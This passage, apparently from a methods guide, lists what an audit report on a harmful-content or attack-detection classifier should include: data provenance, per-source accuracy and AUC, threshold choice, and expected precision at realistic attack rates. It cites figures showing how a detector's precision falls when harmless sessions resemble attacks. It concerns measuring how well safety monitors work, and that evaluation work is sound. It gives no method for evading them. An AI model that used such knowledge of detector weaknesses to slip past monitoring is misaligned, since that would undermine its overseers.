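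- where each source came from, who labelled it and under what instructions
- how many examples of each label each source contains, before and after any exclusions
- which examples are related, such as paraphrases or turns of one conversation, and how many independent groups they form
- any cleaning or correction, whether it used the labels, and whether the final analysis still included source
- the accuracy of guessing from source alone
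- accuracy and AUC with intervals, overall and for each source, and accuracy for each combination of source and label
- how the developer chose the threshold, the proportion of harmful examples at the time, and any later adjustment
- expected precision at the rate of harm in actual use, and what kinds of harmless example it assumes
- the tolerance, the smallest effect the audit could reliably detect, and which analyses the auditor planned in advance

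A detector's expected precision can depend heavily on the kinds of harmless example it faces. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues' detector with an AUC of 0.879 had an expected precision of 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% if they were all chosen to resemble attacks.

If there are many sources, the report should also estimate how the classifier would do on a new one, but two files are far too few for this. In a companion guide to the checklist, Debray and colleagues suggest combining the results from each source in a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the sources as a sample from a wider population, and giving a prediction interval for the next source.

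The guide also objects to the word "validation", because it suggests that a study ends in a yes or a no when its purpose is to measure how well a model performs. The same objection applies to the four verdicts. A developer who reads only "property present but score inflated" can't tell whether the classifier is good enough to use, so the report should put the balanced accuracy and its interval next to the verdict. In the example, the developer's classifier has a balanced accuracy of 68.5%, give or take 3.4 points.
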